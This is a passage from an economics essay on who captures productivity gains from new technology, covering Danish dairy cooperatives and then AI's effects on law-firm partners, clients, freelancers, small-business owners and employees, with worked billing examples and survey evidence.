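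On-board computers let a carrier check on a truck driver from a distance. The separator changed how people made butter but not how they kept cows, so a distant owner would still have found it hard to tell whether somebody had fed and milked the animals carefully. Farmers therefore had good reason to keep owning their farms, and only the creamery had to be large. The two-café model omits the equivalent case, in which the managers keep their cafés and own the headquarters together.

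### Why Denmark and not everywhere

Technology alone did not determine the form of ownership. Cooperatives spread later and less successfully in Ireland than in Denmark, although Irish farmers also had small herds and could buy cream separators. Historians have attributed the difference to Denmark's more secure property rights and to the absence there of the conflicts that divided Irish farmers.

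Even within Denmark, earlier dairies seem to have affected where cooperatives appeared. From the 1760s, some large estates built very hygienic central dairies on a model from Holstein, now in northern Germany. In *‘Getting to Denmark’*, Boberg-Fazlic, Jensen and colleagues (2020) divided the country into 38,370 squares of one square kilometre and measured each square's exposure, or closeness, to those dairies and to the cooperatives of 1890. Squares more exposed to the estate dairies had more cooperatives nearby. An increase of one standard deviation in that exposure, a typical difference between places, was associated with an increase in exposure to cooperatives equal to 42% of the average.

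The link between estate dairies and cooperatives remained after the researchers controlled for land quality, in case estates had simply built dairies where the land suited cows, and used distance to Sofiendal, the first estate to adopt the system, as a source of variation that should have no other connection with cooperatives. They interpret this as evidence that ideas about dairying spread gradually from the estates to the peasants, who also kept more cattle in those areas. On this account, the separator favoured cooperatives only where farmers already knew enough to run one.

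Areas with cooperatives also paid more income tax by the start of the twentieth century, which suggests that farmers kept a good part of the gain. Boberg-Fazlic and colleagues treat this as tentative, since prosperous areas may have found it easier to start a cooperative. British consumers, who bought much of the butter, may have gained as well. A creamery worker who kept no cows of her own had no claim on the creamery's profits.

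## AI in law, accounting and other professional partnerships

Most large law firms are still partnerships, as investment banks once were, and their partners earn much of their income from work that salaried juniors do and clients pay for by the hour. AI can now do some of that work much faster, so these firms show early signs of how owners, staff and clients will divide the gain.

### What partners earn from other people's hours

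Partners in a law firm profit from the hours billed by associates, the salaried lawyers who are not partners. Lawyers call this arrangement leverage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an associate bills clients for 1,600 hours a year at $500 an hour, which brings in $800,000. Her pay, benefits and office cost $400,000, or $250 for each hour billed, and the partners keep the other $400,000. A partner with four such associates makes $1.6 million a year from them, before billing any hours of her own.

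A partner with *n* associates earns *n*(*hr* − *S*) a year from their work, where *h* is the hours each associate bills, *r* is the hourly rate and *S* is each associate's annual cost. Because *S* is mostly salary and rent, it doesn't fall when *h* does. Suppose an associate bills $800,000 a year and costs $400,000. If AI cuts the associate's billed hours by a tenth and no other work replaces them, revenue falls by $80,000 and the partner loses a fifth of the profit from that associate.

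Few people in these partnerships are entitled to the profits left after expenses. Kirkland & Ellis took in $10.6 billion in 2025 and has 4,145 lawyers, according to Above the Law's *The 2026 Am Law 100 Is Out* (2026). The Global Legal Post's *Kirkland's revenue jumps 20% to top $10bn* reports that only 595 of them are equity partners, who own the firm. They made an average of $11.1 million each, or about $6.6 billion together, which is 63% of revenue. The Global Legal Post's figures also imply that around 2,000 people at Kirkland have the title of partner, so more than two-thirds of them own none of the firm.

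### Half the hours, two kinds of bill

Suppose a client needs contracts reviewed, and the job takes associates 100 hours. At the rates above, the client pays $50,000, the associates cost $25,000 and the partners keep $25,000. The firm then buys an AI tool that halves the hours and costs $1,000 for this job. The client now pays $25,000 if the firm bills by the hour, but still pays $50,000 if they agreed a fixed fee at the old price.

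The partners' profit also depends on whether the firm leaves the 50 freed hours unused, sells them to other clients at $500 an hour, or employs fewer associates.

| | Client pays | Partners keep, hours unused | Partners keep, hours sold elsewhere | Partners keep, fewer associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $25,000 | – | – |
| Hourly billing, with AI | $25,000 | −$1,000 | $24,000 | $11,500 |
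| Fixed fee, with AI | $50,000 | $24,000 | $49,000 | $36,500 |

Under hourly billing, the client gets the whole saving, and the partners never do better than before. Under a fixed fee, the partners gain only if they find other work for the associates or reduce their number. Associates gain nothing directly in any column, though they keep their jobs in two of them.

Both prices would change. A firm that bills by the hour can raise its rates. If it cut its associates' hours by half, a rate of $770 would restore the partners' $25,000, and the client would still pay $11,500 less than before. A firm that charges a fixed fee has to compete for its next job with rivals that have the same tool. Partners who cut staff would earn more than they did before AI at any fee above $38,500, so rivals could lower their bids substantially.

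In practice, clients don't pay for every hour that juniors record. US firms collect 85.6% of the value of associates' time, according to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026). If the client in the example would have refused to pay for 14 of the 100 hours, the firm loses no revenue when AI removes those 14. Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, thinks this is one reason firms have adopted AI without losing income.

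### A boom that came from higher rates

Partners have prospered while adopting AI. The table combines Thomson Reuters' data on 184 US firms with figures for profit per equity partner from LawFuel's *2026 Am Law 100* (2026) for the United States and Rose (2026), in *PwC*, for the United Kingdom. PwC, an accounting and consulting partnership, surveys the 100 largest UK law firms every year.

| | Change on the year before |
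|---|---|
| Profit per equity partner, 100 largest US firms, 2025 | +14%, to $3.59 million |
| Profit per equity partner, ten largest UK firms, 2026 survey | +10.3%, to £1.82 million |
| Profit of the average US firm, 2025 | +13% |
| Hourly rates agreed with clients, US, 2025 | +7.3% |
| Hours billed, US, 2025 | +1.9% |
| Number of lawyers, US, 2025 | +2.9% |
| Spending per associate, US, 2025 | +3.8% |

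Higher rates explain most of this. If an associate's rate rose by 7.3% and her cost by 3.8%, the gap between them in the earlier example would widen from $250 an hour to $277, or by 11%, even without AI. The number of lawyers grew faster than the hours they billed, so the average lawyer billed slightly fewer hours. Lawyers may have got more done in each hour, but data on hours don't measure that.

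Thomson Reuters attributes the extra work to trade wars and changes in regulation. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that AI-related work was also raising demand. In the UK survey, two-thirds of firms had started using AI, but only 8% reported making money from it.

In January 2026 Thomson Reuters forecast that the hours clients buy from law firms would be shrinking by the middle of the year. Those hours grew by 2.7% in the first quarter, according to its *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026*, and firms' average revenue rose by 12.4% over the first half. But firms' costs rose by more than 8% in the first quarter, faster than the rates they charge.

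### Clients ask for their share

KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's partnerships around the world, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to pass on the savings it made from AI or risk losing the work. The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026) reports that the fee fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025. KPMG also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so AI may account for only part of the cut. Audit fees overall were still rising in every European country but one.

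In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that three Wall Street banks were pressing their law firms on fees. Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026) summarises what each bank did. Goldman Sachs asked firms how much time AI was saving them and expected a share of the savings. Citigroup began asking firms bidding for work to explain their AI savings. Its global head of legal, Adam Meshel, said that if AI had reduced the hours, "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction". Morgan Stanley said it would put most of its outside legal work out to competitive bidding by the end of 2026 and pay for it under arrangements such as fixed fees.

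The banks had reason to complain about prices, since associates at the largest US firms cost an average of $798 an hour in 2026, a third more than in 2023. A restructuring partner told 9fin, a financial news service, that requests for savings from AI were "in almost every pitch I see".

Morgan Stanley's general counsel, Eric Grossman, thinks firms could stay as profitable if they use AI to take on more matters, according to eDiscovery Today's *Wall Street Banks Challenge the Billable Hour Model* (2026). In the contract example, a fixed fee of $30,000 would save the client $20,000 and leave the partners with $29,000 if the firm sold the 50 freed hours elsewhere. This works for one firm, but if every firm halved the hours it spends on each matter, clients would have to buy twice as much legal work to keep everyone busy.

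Some commentators quoted by eDiscovery Today argue that nobody demanded a discount when word processors replaced typewriters. The comparison is weak because clients pay for associates' hours, whereas typists' time was mostly overhead.

So far the demands have changed few bills. Thomson Reuters found that 90% of spending on outside lawyers was still billed at standard hourly rates, and that more than 80% of companies' senior lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI. Almost half of large firms told Citi's law firms group in 2026 that AI had affected their pricing. But Gretta Rusanow, who heads the group's advisory services, said firms had not yet made a formal, firm-wide move to other kinds of fee. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work. LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) reports that fixed or value-based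 fees cover a growing share of the work in Britain.

AI can also raise the cost of a case. Lawyers for the former chief executive of Lush, the cosmetics company, wanted to use AI to review up to 30,000 documents. *Ex-Lush chief's lawyers hike costs* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that they increased their costs because they would let only senior lawyers, who charge the highest fees, train the model. The firm therefore recovered some of the saving on junior hours through fees for senior hours.

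Clients have gained more by sending work elsewhere. In 2025 they moved routine matters from the largest US firms, where the average lawyer's standard rate passed $1,000 an hour, to firms charging around $600. Thomson Reuters calculates that clients therefore paid less for the average hour than in 2024, even though firms' rates had risen. Clients can also do the work themselves. Ford is hiring more in-house lawyers where AI makes that cheaper, and *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) describes British companies doing the same. In PwC's survey, 68% of firms feared that clients would automate work or press for lower rates.

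All these clients are large. A bank that hires fifty firms can compare their bills and threaten to leave, but a family that hires a solicitor once in ten years can't tell how long the work should take.

### Junior staff

The number of lawyers at US firms has grown strongly for three years, with the average firm outside the largest hundred adding more than 8% since January 2023. If partners were using AI to replace associates, that number should have started to fall. But it includes all lawyers, so it would not show whether firms were hiring experienced lawyers in place of graduates. Pay per associate rose only about half as much as billing rates, so associates got little of the increase in what clients paid.

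Prospects for beginners look worse in accounting and consulting. The Irish Times has reported that firms such as KPMG have slowed graduate recruitment in the UK, and that top consultancies have frozen starting salaries as AI threatens a staffing model built on many juniors. These reports don't separate the effect of AI from that of weak demand for consulting.

Staff with AI skills may do better. *Human Resources Director* cites a PwC estimate that professional services jobs that ask for AI skills pay 67% more than similar jobs that don't. That fits the scarcity view, although people with these skills probably differ in other ways too.

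The Lush case also suggests a longer-term problem for partners. The lawyers trusted only experienced people to train the model, and lawyers usually gain that experience by doing the junior work that AI now takes over.

### How partnerships pay for AI

A partnership can't sell shares to the public, so it pays for AI out of this year's profits, the partners' own capital or a loan. Like cooperative members, partners close to retirement therefore have a reason to oppose an investment that pays off after they leave.

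Ellerman (2025), in *Why 'Fair Market Valuations' are Inappropriate for Employee-Owned Firms and Partnerships*, describes how a partnership keeps a capital account for each partner. The account holds her initial contribution plus her share of each year's profit, minus what she withdraws. When she retires, she gets the balance but no share of later profits, which belong to whoever is a partner then. In the old investment banks, as described earlier, retiring partners instead sold their stakes to the next generation.

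So far AI has cost firms too little for partners' retirement dates to matter much. Law firms in Citi's 2025 survey spent 0.11% of their revenue on generative AI (Strom, 2025, *Here Is How Big Law Is Preparing to Pay*). Another estimate put AI tools at $50 to $350 per lawyer a month. The higher figure comes to $4,200 a year, or 0.3% of the $1.39 million that the average lawyer at the hundred largest US firms brings in. Subscriptions also pay off within the year.

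Strom's sources expected costs to double or more once trial prices ended. The head of McDermott Will & Emery speculated about firms spending $30 million a year, around 1.3% of his firm's revenue, and gave the cost of AI as one reason for the firm's merger with Schulte Roth & Zabel. At Kirkland, 1.3% of revenue would cost each equity partner about $230,000, or 2% of her income. Smaller firms have less room to absorb such costs. Porzio Bromberg & Newman wanted AI for a handful of lawyers, but one vendor would sell it licences only for all 110, according to Law360's *Law Firms Push Back On AI Vendors' All-Or-Nothing Pricing*. At $350 a month each, 110 licences cost $462,000 a year and five cost $21,000.

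Lawyers' time may be the larger expense. According to LawFuel's *A&O Shearman’s $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026), A&O Shearman's $1.1 billion commitment to AI consists mostly of lawyers' hours, not cash. The real cost depends on whether the firm could have sold those hours to clients. In the contract example, an hour that a client would have bought costs the partners $500 in lost revenue, while an hour that would have gone unused costs them nothing extra because they pay the associate anyway. Building tools also takes longer to pay off than a subscription, so partners near retirement have more reason to resist it.

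Scale helps with all of this, and the largest firms are growing faster than the rest. The ten largest UK firms increased their share of the top hundred's fees from 45% to 51% in two years. PwC attributes the gain to their size and international reach, so AI is at most one of several causes.

### Selling to outside investors

An outside investor can supply the capital that retiring partners don't want to risk, and can also pay them for a share of future profits. Suppose ten partners share $6 million a year equally, and an investor pays them $18 million for 30% of all future profits. Each partner receives $1.8 million and gives up $180,000 a year. A partner who retires in three years gives up $540,000 and comes out $1.26 million ahead. An associate who becomes a partner the year after the sale and stays for 25 years gives up $4.5 million and receives nothing from the sale. Ignoring interest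 and growth, partners with less than ten years left gain from the deal, while those with more than ten years left and all future partners lose.

According to Ellerman's argument, the money partners receive from a sale to outsiders comes from profits that future partners would have claimed. Inside a partnership, nobody can sell those profits because future partners will have their own claim on them. A sale to outsiders lets the present partners cash in part of that claim, and the next generation becomes more like employees.

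Accounting firms have gone furthest in taking outside investors. US states generally require accountants to own most of any firm that signs audits, so a firm splits in two to take money from private equity funds, which buy companies to resell them later. Accountants keep the audit practice, and the investors buy into a separate company that does the tax and consulting work. EisnerAmper made such a deal with TowerBrook Capital Partners in 2021, and Grant Thornton's US firm made one with New Mountain Capital in 2024.

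Partners typically receive part of the sale price in cash and part in shares of the new company, and accept a lower yearly income in return. The terms are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell how much of the proceeds reached younger partners or staff. When a fund resells its stake, as New Mountain agreed to do with the accounting firm Citrin Cooperman in 2025, most of the price for that stake goes to the fund and its investors.

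Law firms are harder to buy. The American Bar Association's model rule, which nearly every US state follows, bars non-lawyers from owning a share in a law firm. Arizona dropped the rule in 2021, and KPMG obtained a licence to practise law there in 2025. England and Wales opened law firms to outside owners under a 2007 act. Yet only 30% of the firms in PwC's survey were worried about new kinds of competitor. PwC calls this a possible "strategic blind spot" because private equity can combine capital with technology. In Sweden, Colliander (2026) reports in *Storbankerna kräver AI-rabatt av advokatbyråerna*, published by the business site Realtid, that a private-equity-owned firm called AGRD is taking over the Malmö office of the law firm Setterwalls.

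Some investors buy service firms to automate them. The US venture capital firms General Catalyst and Thrive Capital have backed companies that acquire accounting practices or other service businesses and fit them with AI tools. With a fixed fee and fewer staff, the contract job in the example yields $36,500 instead of $25,000. An investor who expects that increase can offer the partners more than the firm is worth to them today, which gives them some of the gain in advance. But if clients switch to rivals with the same tools, or insist on paying by the hour, the investors will have paid for a gain that goes to the clients.

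### Who is ahead so far

Rankings, bank surveys and Thomson Reuters data all show that the equity partners of large law firms are better off than before their firms adopted AI. The evidence that AI caused this is weak, because billing rates were already rising fast and few firms can point to money they have made from the technology.

Clients come next, mostly large ones. The KPMG fee cut is small, and the banks have announced more savings than they have made so far. Hourly billing also hides some of clients' gains, because a bill for fewer hours on the same job isn't recorded as a price cut. The US legal employment figures show no loss of jobs, but they don't measure whether graduates find it harder to get hired. Partners who sold to private equity have already received cash, whatever effect AI turns out to have, while the buyers' return depends on future profits.

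None of this isolates the effect of ownership, because nearly all the law firms in these surveys are partnerships. Accounting could provide a better test. Firms that sold stakes to private equity now compete with firms that their partners still own, and both groups can buy the same AI tools. If the groups start to differ in how many graduates they hire or how much they charge, ownership would be a plausible reason, although the firms that sold may have been different from the start.

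## AI in owner-run businesses, cooperatives and corporations

Partners in large law firms were already doing well before AI, so it is hard to tell how much AI has added to their profits. The evidence is better for some other kinds of firm. Researchers have run an experiment on small-business owners, followed freelancers on an online marketplace, and matched Danish workers' chatbot use with their pay. But none of these studies compares firms with different types of owner, and there is almost no evidence on worker cooperatives.

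### An AI adviser for Kenyan business owners

An owner-operator has the simplest claim on a productivity gain, because she doesn't have to share the profit. She also bears the whole loss if she follows bad advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found both gains and losses among 640 small-business owners in Kenya, who ran businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom of the sample to about $340 near the top.

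The researchers picked 322 of the owners at random and gave them free use of an AI adviser through WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 owners got a standard business guide. Only one person in the study mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business, so the experiment in effect compared AI advice with no advice. All the owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys beforehand and four during the next two months.

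On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been below the median before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it. Owners above the median may have done more than 15% better. After Otis and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made, the loss was still statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.02), but the gain was not (p = 0.09).

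The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. When describing recent changes, 39% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 points higher among those with it. Stronger owners were more likely to describe changes that suited their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé or finding another source of power for blackouts. Otis and colleagues looked for these differences after seeing the main results, so this explanation is less certain than those results.

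If this is right, some of the weaker owners' loss went to their customers. An owner who cuts her prices by 10% and sells the same amount loses 10% of her revenue, and her customers save that money. Customers can therefore benefit from AI even when it has not made the firm more productive.

Newer models give better advice and can do some of the work, so the average effect might be positive today. Two months is also a short time for a business to change. But an owner still has to choose which suggestions to follow, and holding both the residual claim and residual control did not help the weaker owners choose well.

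### Freelancers after ChatGPT

A freelancer owns her business, but her clients can buy the same AI that she uses. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) examines freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It compares people whose work AI could already do, such as proofreaders, with people in less affected work, such as video editors.

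*Is generative AI a job killer?*, a summary by the same researchers for the US think tank Brookings, reports that the exposed freelancers won about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less. These figures imply that the average contract paid about 3% less. Designers had losses of the same size after the first popular image generators appeared earlier in 2022. The data cover only the first six to eight months after each launch, and the losses were still growing at the end.

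Within each occupation, freelancers with the best records lost the most. Hui and colleagues suggest that AI let less experienced people produce work of similar quality, so clients saw less reason to pay extra for a strong reputation. In Kenya, by contrast, the stronger owners seem to have gained and the weaker ones lost. One likely reason is that AI can help almost anyone do a well-defined task such as proofreading, while a shop owner first has to decide what to do.

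Clients' spending shows a much larger fall in demand. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, tracked payments by businesses that use Ramp, a US provider of payment cards and expense software. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, the share of these businesses' spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to AI developers rose from zero to nearly 3%. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 have stopped entirely.

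For a business that spends $1 million a year, this means paying freelancers $1,400 instead of $6,600 and AI developers almost $30,000. The savings on freelancers cover only about a sixth of the AI bill, so most of the AI spending must be for something other than replacing freelancers. The freelancers still lose nearly four-fifths of their income from that business. Some of the change may come from which companies joined Ramp during these years, and some clients may now pay freelancers directly instead of through a marketplace.

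Freelancers who do AI-related work seem to be doing better. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares Upwork job posts that ask for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output with all other posts.

| AI-related posts compared with others | Without adjustment | Same type of work and same month |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for a fixed-price project | +70% | +52% |
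| Hourly rate offered | +9% | +1.5% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of an hourly contract | – | +41% |

Clients pay for many more hours of AI-related work, but hardly any more for each hour. A freelancer whose AI tools let her finish more in an hour earns about the same, and the client gets the extra output. Chin and colleagues note that the larger fixed-price budgets probably reflect larger projects. Chin and colleagues work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit from good news about AI and freelancing. Their figures cover what clients offered and which contracts went ahead, so they leave out people who found no work. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall in the two years from early 2023.

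As in law firms, a fixed fee lets a freelancer keep the benefit of faster work only until a rival undercuts her. In interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a 25-year-old graphic designer said a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in at most 15 minutes. He would be far better off if he could keep charging the old price, but he said many designers were losing their jobs. Of the 30 freelancers, 21 used AI in their work and 16, including 13 of those users, said it was replacing human work. People who fear the technology may have to use it anyway, because a designer who still takes three days can't match the new price.

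### More people start firms alone

AI may also change how many people own a business, which would fit the view that technology decides which forms of ownership survive. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses registration records for 12.8 million new firms in China and finds that the number of new firms rose substantially after ChatGPT's launch, mainly in places with more AI expertise. Small firms and first-time founders account for the entire increase. New firms in the places with more AI expertise also had fewer shareholders and smaller executive teams than before.

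*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds a similar shift towards solo founders. The most successful new ventures still come mostly from teams, and the number of high-quality ventures has not risen in proportion.

These studies count new firms but don't measure what their owners earn. If someone loses a job that paid 70,000 and then makes 40,000 from her own business, the number of owner-operators rises by one, but her income falls by 30,000. New owner-operators also compete with existing ones. A growing number of owners therefore doesn't mean that owners are receiving more of the gain from AI.

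### What small-firm workers do with the time

Most people in small firms work for someone else. In May 2026, Ipsos surveyed 1,070 people who worked at US businesses with 2 to 499 employees for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026). Half of them used AI at work, including 43% of those in firms with two to nine employees and 59% of those in firms with 100 to 249. Only 6% of the users had AI run tasks with little human involvement, so few of them were automating whole jobs.

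The survey asked users what they did when AI saved them time, and they could give more than one answer.

| Use of the time saved | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| More work, or better work | 59% |
| Learning, planning or reviewing work | 43% |
| Avoiding overtime or extra hours | 28% |
| New responsibilities | 27% |
| Breaks or personal tasks | 23% |

If pay stays the same, the owner benefits first from any extra work. Avoiding overtime is harder to classify, because a salaried worker gets her evening back but an hourly worker may lose overtime pay. Only time spent on breaks or personal tasks clearly goes to the worker, and she may get it because her employer doesn't know how quickly she now works. In the survey, 19% said their firm's use of AI came mostly from employees trying out tools on their own, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation.

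An office worker who finishes eight hours of work in seven and tells nobody takes the whole gain as an hour of free time, even though she owns none of the firm. She keeps that hour only until her employer notices and gives her more to do. The survey results don't cover pay or profits, so they can't show how much of the extra work brought in money.

### Cooperatives

No study appears to measure how a worker cooperative has divided a gain from generative AI. The research on cooperatives described earlier, such as the survey of 61 Italian industrial cooperatives and the interviews at Mondragon, mostly concerns factories and digital technology other than generative AI. The evidence on ESOP plants ends in 2022.

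A cooperative's gain from AI would be hard to measure, partly because the members can take it as time off. If AI let them go home an hour earlier every day, their output, pay and profit could all stay the same. To see the gain, a researcher would need to know the members' hours as well as the accounts.

The results for freelancers do suggest that AI could shift income from a cooperative's high earners to its other members. In the earlier example of a ten-person cooperative, seven members had to pay three high earners 90,000 each to keep them, which left about 64,300 for each of the seven. Suppose AI raises what each of the seven brings in from 60,000 to 75,000, while the three still bring in 100,000 each. Other employers now see less difference between strong and average workers, so they offer the three only 80,000. The cooperative has 825,000 to share, and an equal split gives everyone 82,500.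 The three have no reason to leave, although each earns 7,500 less than before, while each of the seven earns about 18,200 more.

In a shareholder corporation, the owners could pay the three 80,000 and keep the difference. AI that narrows the gap between workers would therefore make equal pay easier for a cooperative to sustain, and its low earners would gain more than those in other firms. AI that widens the gap, as it seems to have done among the Kenyan owners, would make equal pay harder to sustain.

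### Pay and hours in Denmark

The best evidence on what employees receive comes from Denmark. In late 2024, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered a survey on chatbots. They worked in 11 occupations that AI affects strongly, including accounting, law, marketing, software development and teaching. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) matches their answers with official records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

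Humlum and Vestergaard found that workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to. But these workers already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Since then, the pay and hours of users and non-users have moved together, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They also found no effect on the pay of people who used chatbots every day, or of those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

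Workplaces that encouraged chatbots neither gained nor lost jobs compared with those that didn't. Early-career employment has fallen in several of the 11 occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the fall.

Workers may have shared in the gain even though the average effect is close to zero, because the gain may be too small to detect in pay. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved at 3%. Suppose a worker who produces 100 and earns 65 fills the saved time with equally useful work and produces 3 more. If she received 30% of that, as staff did after a valuable patent, her pay would rise by 0.9, or about 1.4%. The 2026 estimates can't rule out a rise that small, but the 2025 version's tighter limit of 1% would rule it out.

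The result for workers who reported saving more than an hour a day is more informative. Someone who does eight hours' work in seven and fills the spare hour with similar work produces about 14% more. At the same 30% share, her pay would rise by 6 to 7%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no such rise. Either these workers received much less than the patent study would suggest, or they overestimated the time they saved. An experiment with experienced software developers, which Humlum and Vestergaard cite, supports the second explanation.

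Much of the saved time may also have gone into work that AI created. Most users (85%) spent saved time on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of those tasks are new. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI's output or complying with rules on its use, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. An employee who saves an hour on writing and spends it checking what the AI wrote gains little, and so does her employer.

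The bargaining system didn't seem to affect whether pay rose. Danish teachers' pay follows central agreements, while software developers and marketing staff negotiate individually. The developers and marketing staff reported saving more time than the teachers. Neither group's pay rose measurably, although the estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

Some users did gain by changing jobs. Since ChatGPT's launch, chatbot users have been more likely than non-users to switch occupation. Pay for users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than for other employed Danes, but many people get a rise when they change jobs, even without AI. Workers who move to a better-paying employer are also gaining from their market value, which doesn't require owning a share in any firm.

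The study doesn't separate employers by ownership, and the sample includes public employers such as schools. The researchers' data on firms' finances ended in 2022, so they couldn't test whether profits rose where pay did not.

### What executives report

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. More than half of the firms had invested in AI. Labour productivity had risen, most in finance and highly skilled services, and the executives expected bigger gains in 2026. There was little sign that AI had reduced total employment, but it had shifted work from routine clerical jobs to skilled technical ones. Executives at larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while those at smaller firms expected theirs to grow modestly.

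The executives thought productivity had risen by more than Baslandze and colleagues could measure. The researchers suggest that revenue takes time to catch up. Falling prices would create the same gap, because a firm that passes its gain on to customers produces more without taking in more revenue.

A larger survey found smaller effects. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI, and larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use it. But 89% of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average productivity gain was 0.29%.

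Workers report much larger savings in *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering the United States and six European countries. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used AI in their jobs. AI saved 2.3% of working time across all American workers, including non-users, which is about 5% per user on average, or two hours in a 40-hour week. In Europe the average saving was between 1% and 1.8%.

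Bick and colleagues also found that productivity had grown faster in industries that used more AI. In the United States, industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher had about 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to their earlier trend. They found no clear link between AI use and employment. They warn that these results don't prove cause and effect, since industries that were already improving may have adopted AI sooner. But if AI did raise productivity without reducing jobs, the gain must have gone into pay, profits, lower prices or payments to suppliers.

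Executives expect AI to have much larger effects over the next three years. Those in the United States forecast that it will raise productivity by 2.3% and cut employment by 1.2%, which implies that output will grow by about 1.1%. Suppose a firm pays its workers 60 of every 100 it earns, and its prices and each worker's pay stay the same. It would then earn 101.1 and pay its workers 59.3, leaving 1.8 more for owners and suppliers. Labour's share would fall from 60% to 58.6%. Workers would keep their old share only if pay rose by about 2.3%, in line with productivity. That is slightly more than the largest effect so far that is consistent with the Danish records.

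### The same questions for each kind of firm

The table compares what researchers have measured or executives and workers have reported. Forecasts are not included.

| | Productivity | Owners' income | Employees' pay | Jobs or hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan business owners, 2023 | No data | No change on average; weaker businesses down nearly 10%, stronger perhaps up over 15% | No data | No data |
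| Freelancers in exposed work, 2022–23 | No data | Down 5% | Not applicable | Contracts down 2% |
| Worker cooperatives | No data | No data | No data | No data |
| Danish workplaces, 2022–24 | Users save about 3% of their time | No data | No effect above 2% | No effect above 2% |
| Firms in four countries, 2023–25 | Up 0.29% | No data | No data | No change at over 90% of firms |

Researchers have measured owners' income only for small businesses that owners run themselves. For firms with outside owners, they have measured pay and jobs but not profits. The closest evidence on prices is the implied 3% fall in what freelancers earned per contract. Nobody can therefore say how much of the time employees save has benefited shareholders, how much has benefited customers, and how much has gone into new tasks.

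The evidence on freelancers is the clearest test of the ownership view, and it counts against that view. Freelancers were entitled to all the profit from their businesses and made their own decisions, but their income fell because clients could buy a substitute. Danish employees owned no part of their firms through their jobs, yet their pay held steady. This is partly because a client can stop buying from a freelancer overnight, while an employer has to cut an employee's pay or dismiss her to spend less on her work. This protection may weaken as contracts come up for renewal and firms hire fewer people.

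The largest firms are more often shareholder corporations, so firm size is a rough guide to ownership. Large firms use AI more than small ones and expect to cut more jobs. This fits the idea that outside owners don't consider the losses of the workers they dismiss, but large firms also have more routine clerical work to automate. Comparing large corporations with large cooperatives or employee-owned firms in the same industry would separate the two explanations.

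### What people expect

In June 2026 Ipsos polled 1,533 American adults in the workforce for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group. The resulting report, *AI at Work* (2026), found that 51% expected widespread use of AI at work to benefit only or mostly business owners and executives. Only 6% expected most or all of the benefits to go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit. These answers are predictions, and there is no data on profits yet to check them against.

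Answers also varied with education. Among workers with a college degree, 46% thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. Two-thirds of all workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on people.

Workers seem more hopeful than executives about jobs at their own firms. About 3,000 US employees surveyed for the four-country project expected AI to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected the 1.2% cut. Executives may know more about their firms' plans. Across the four countries, they expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, and current employees may not notice jobs that are never advertised.

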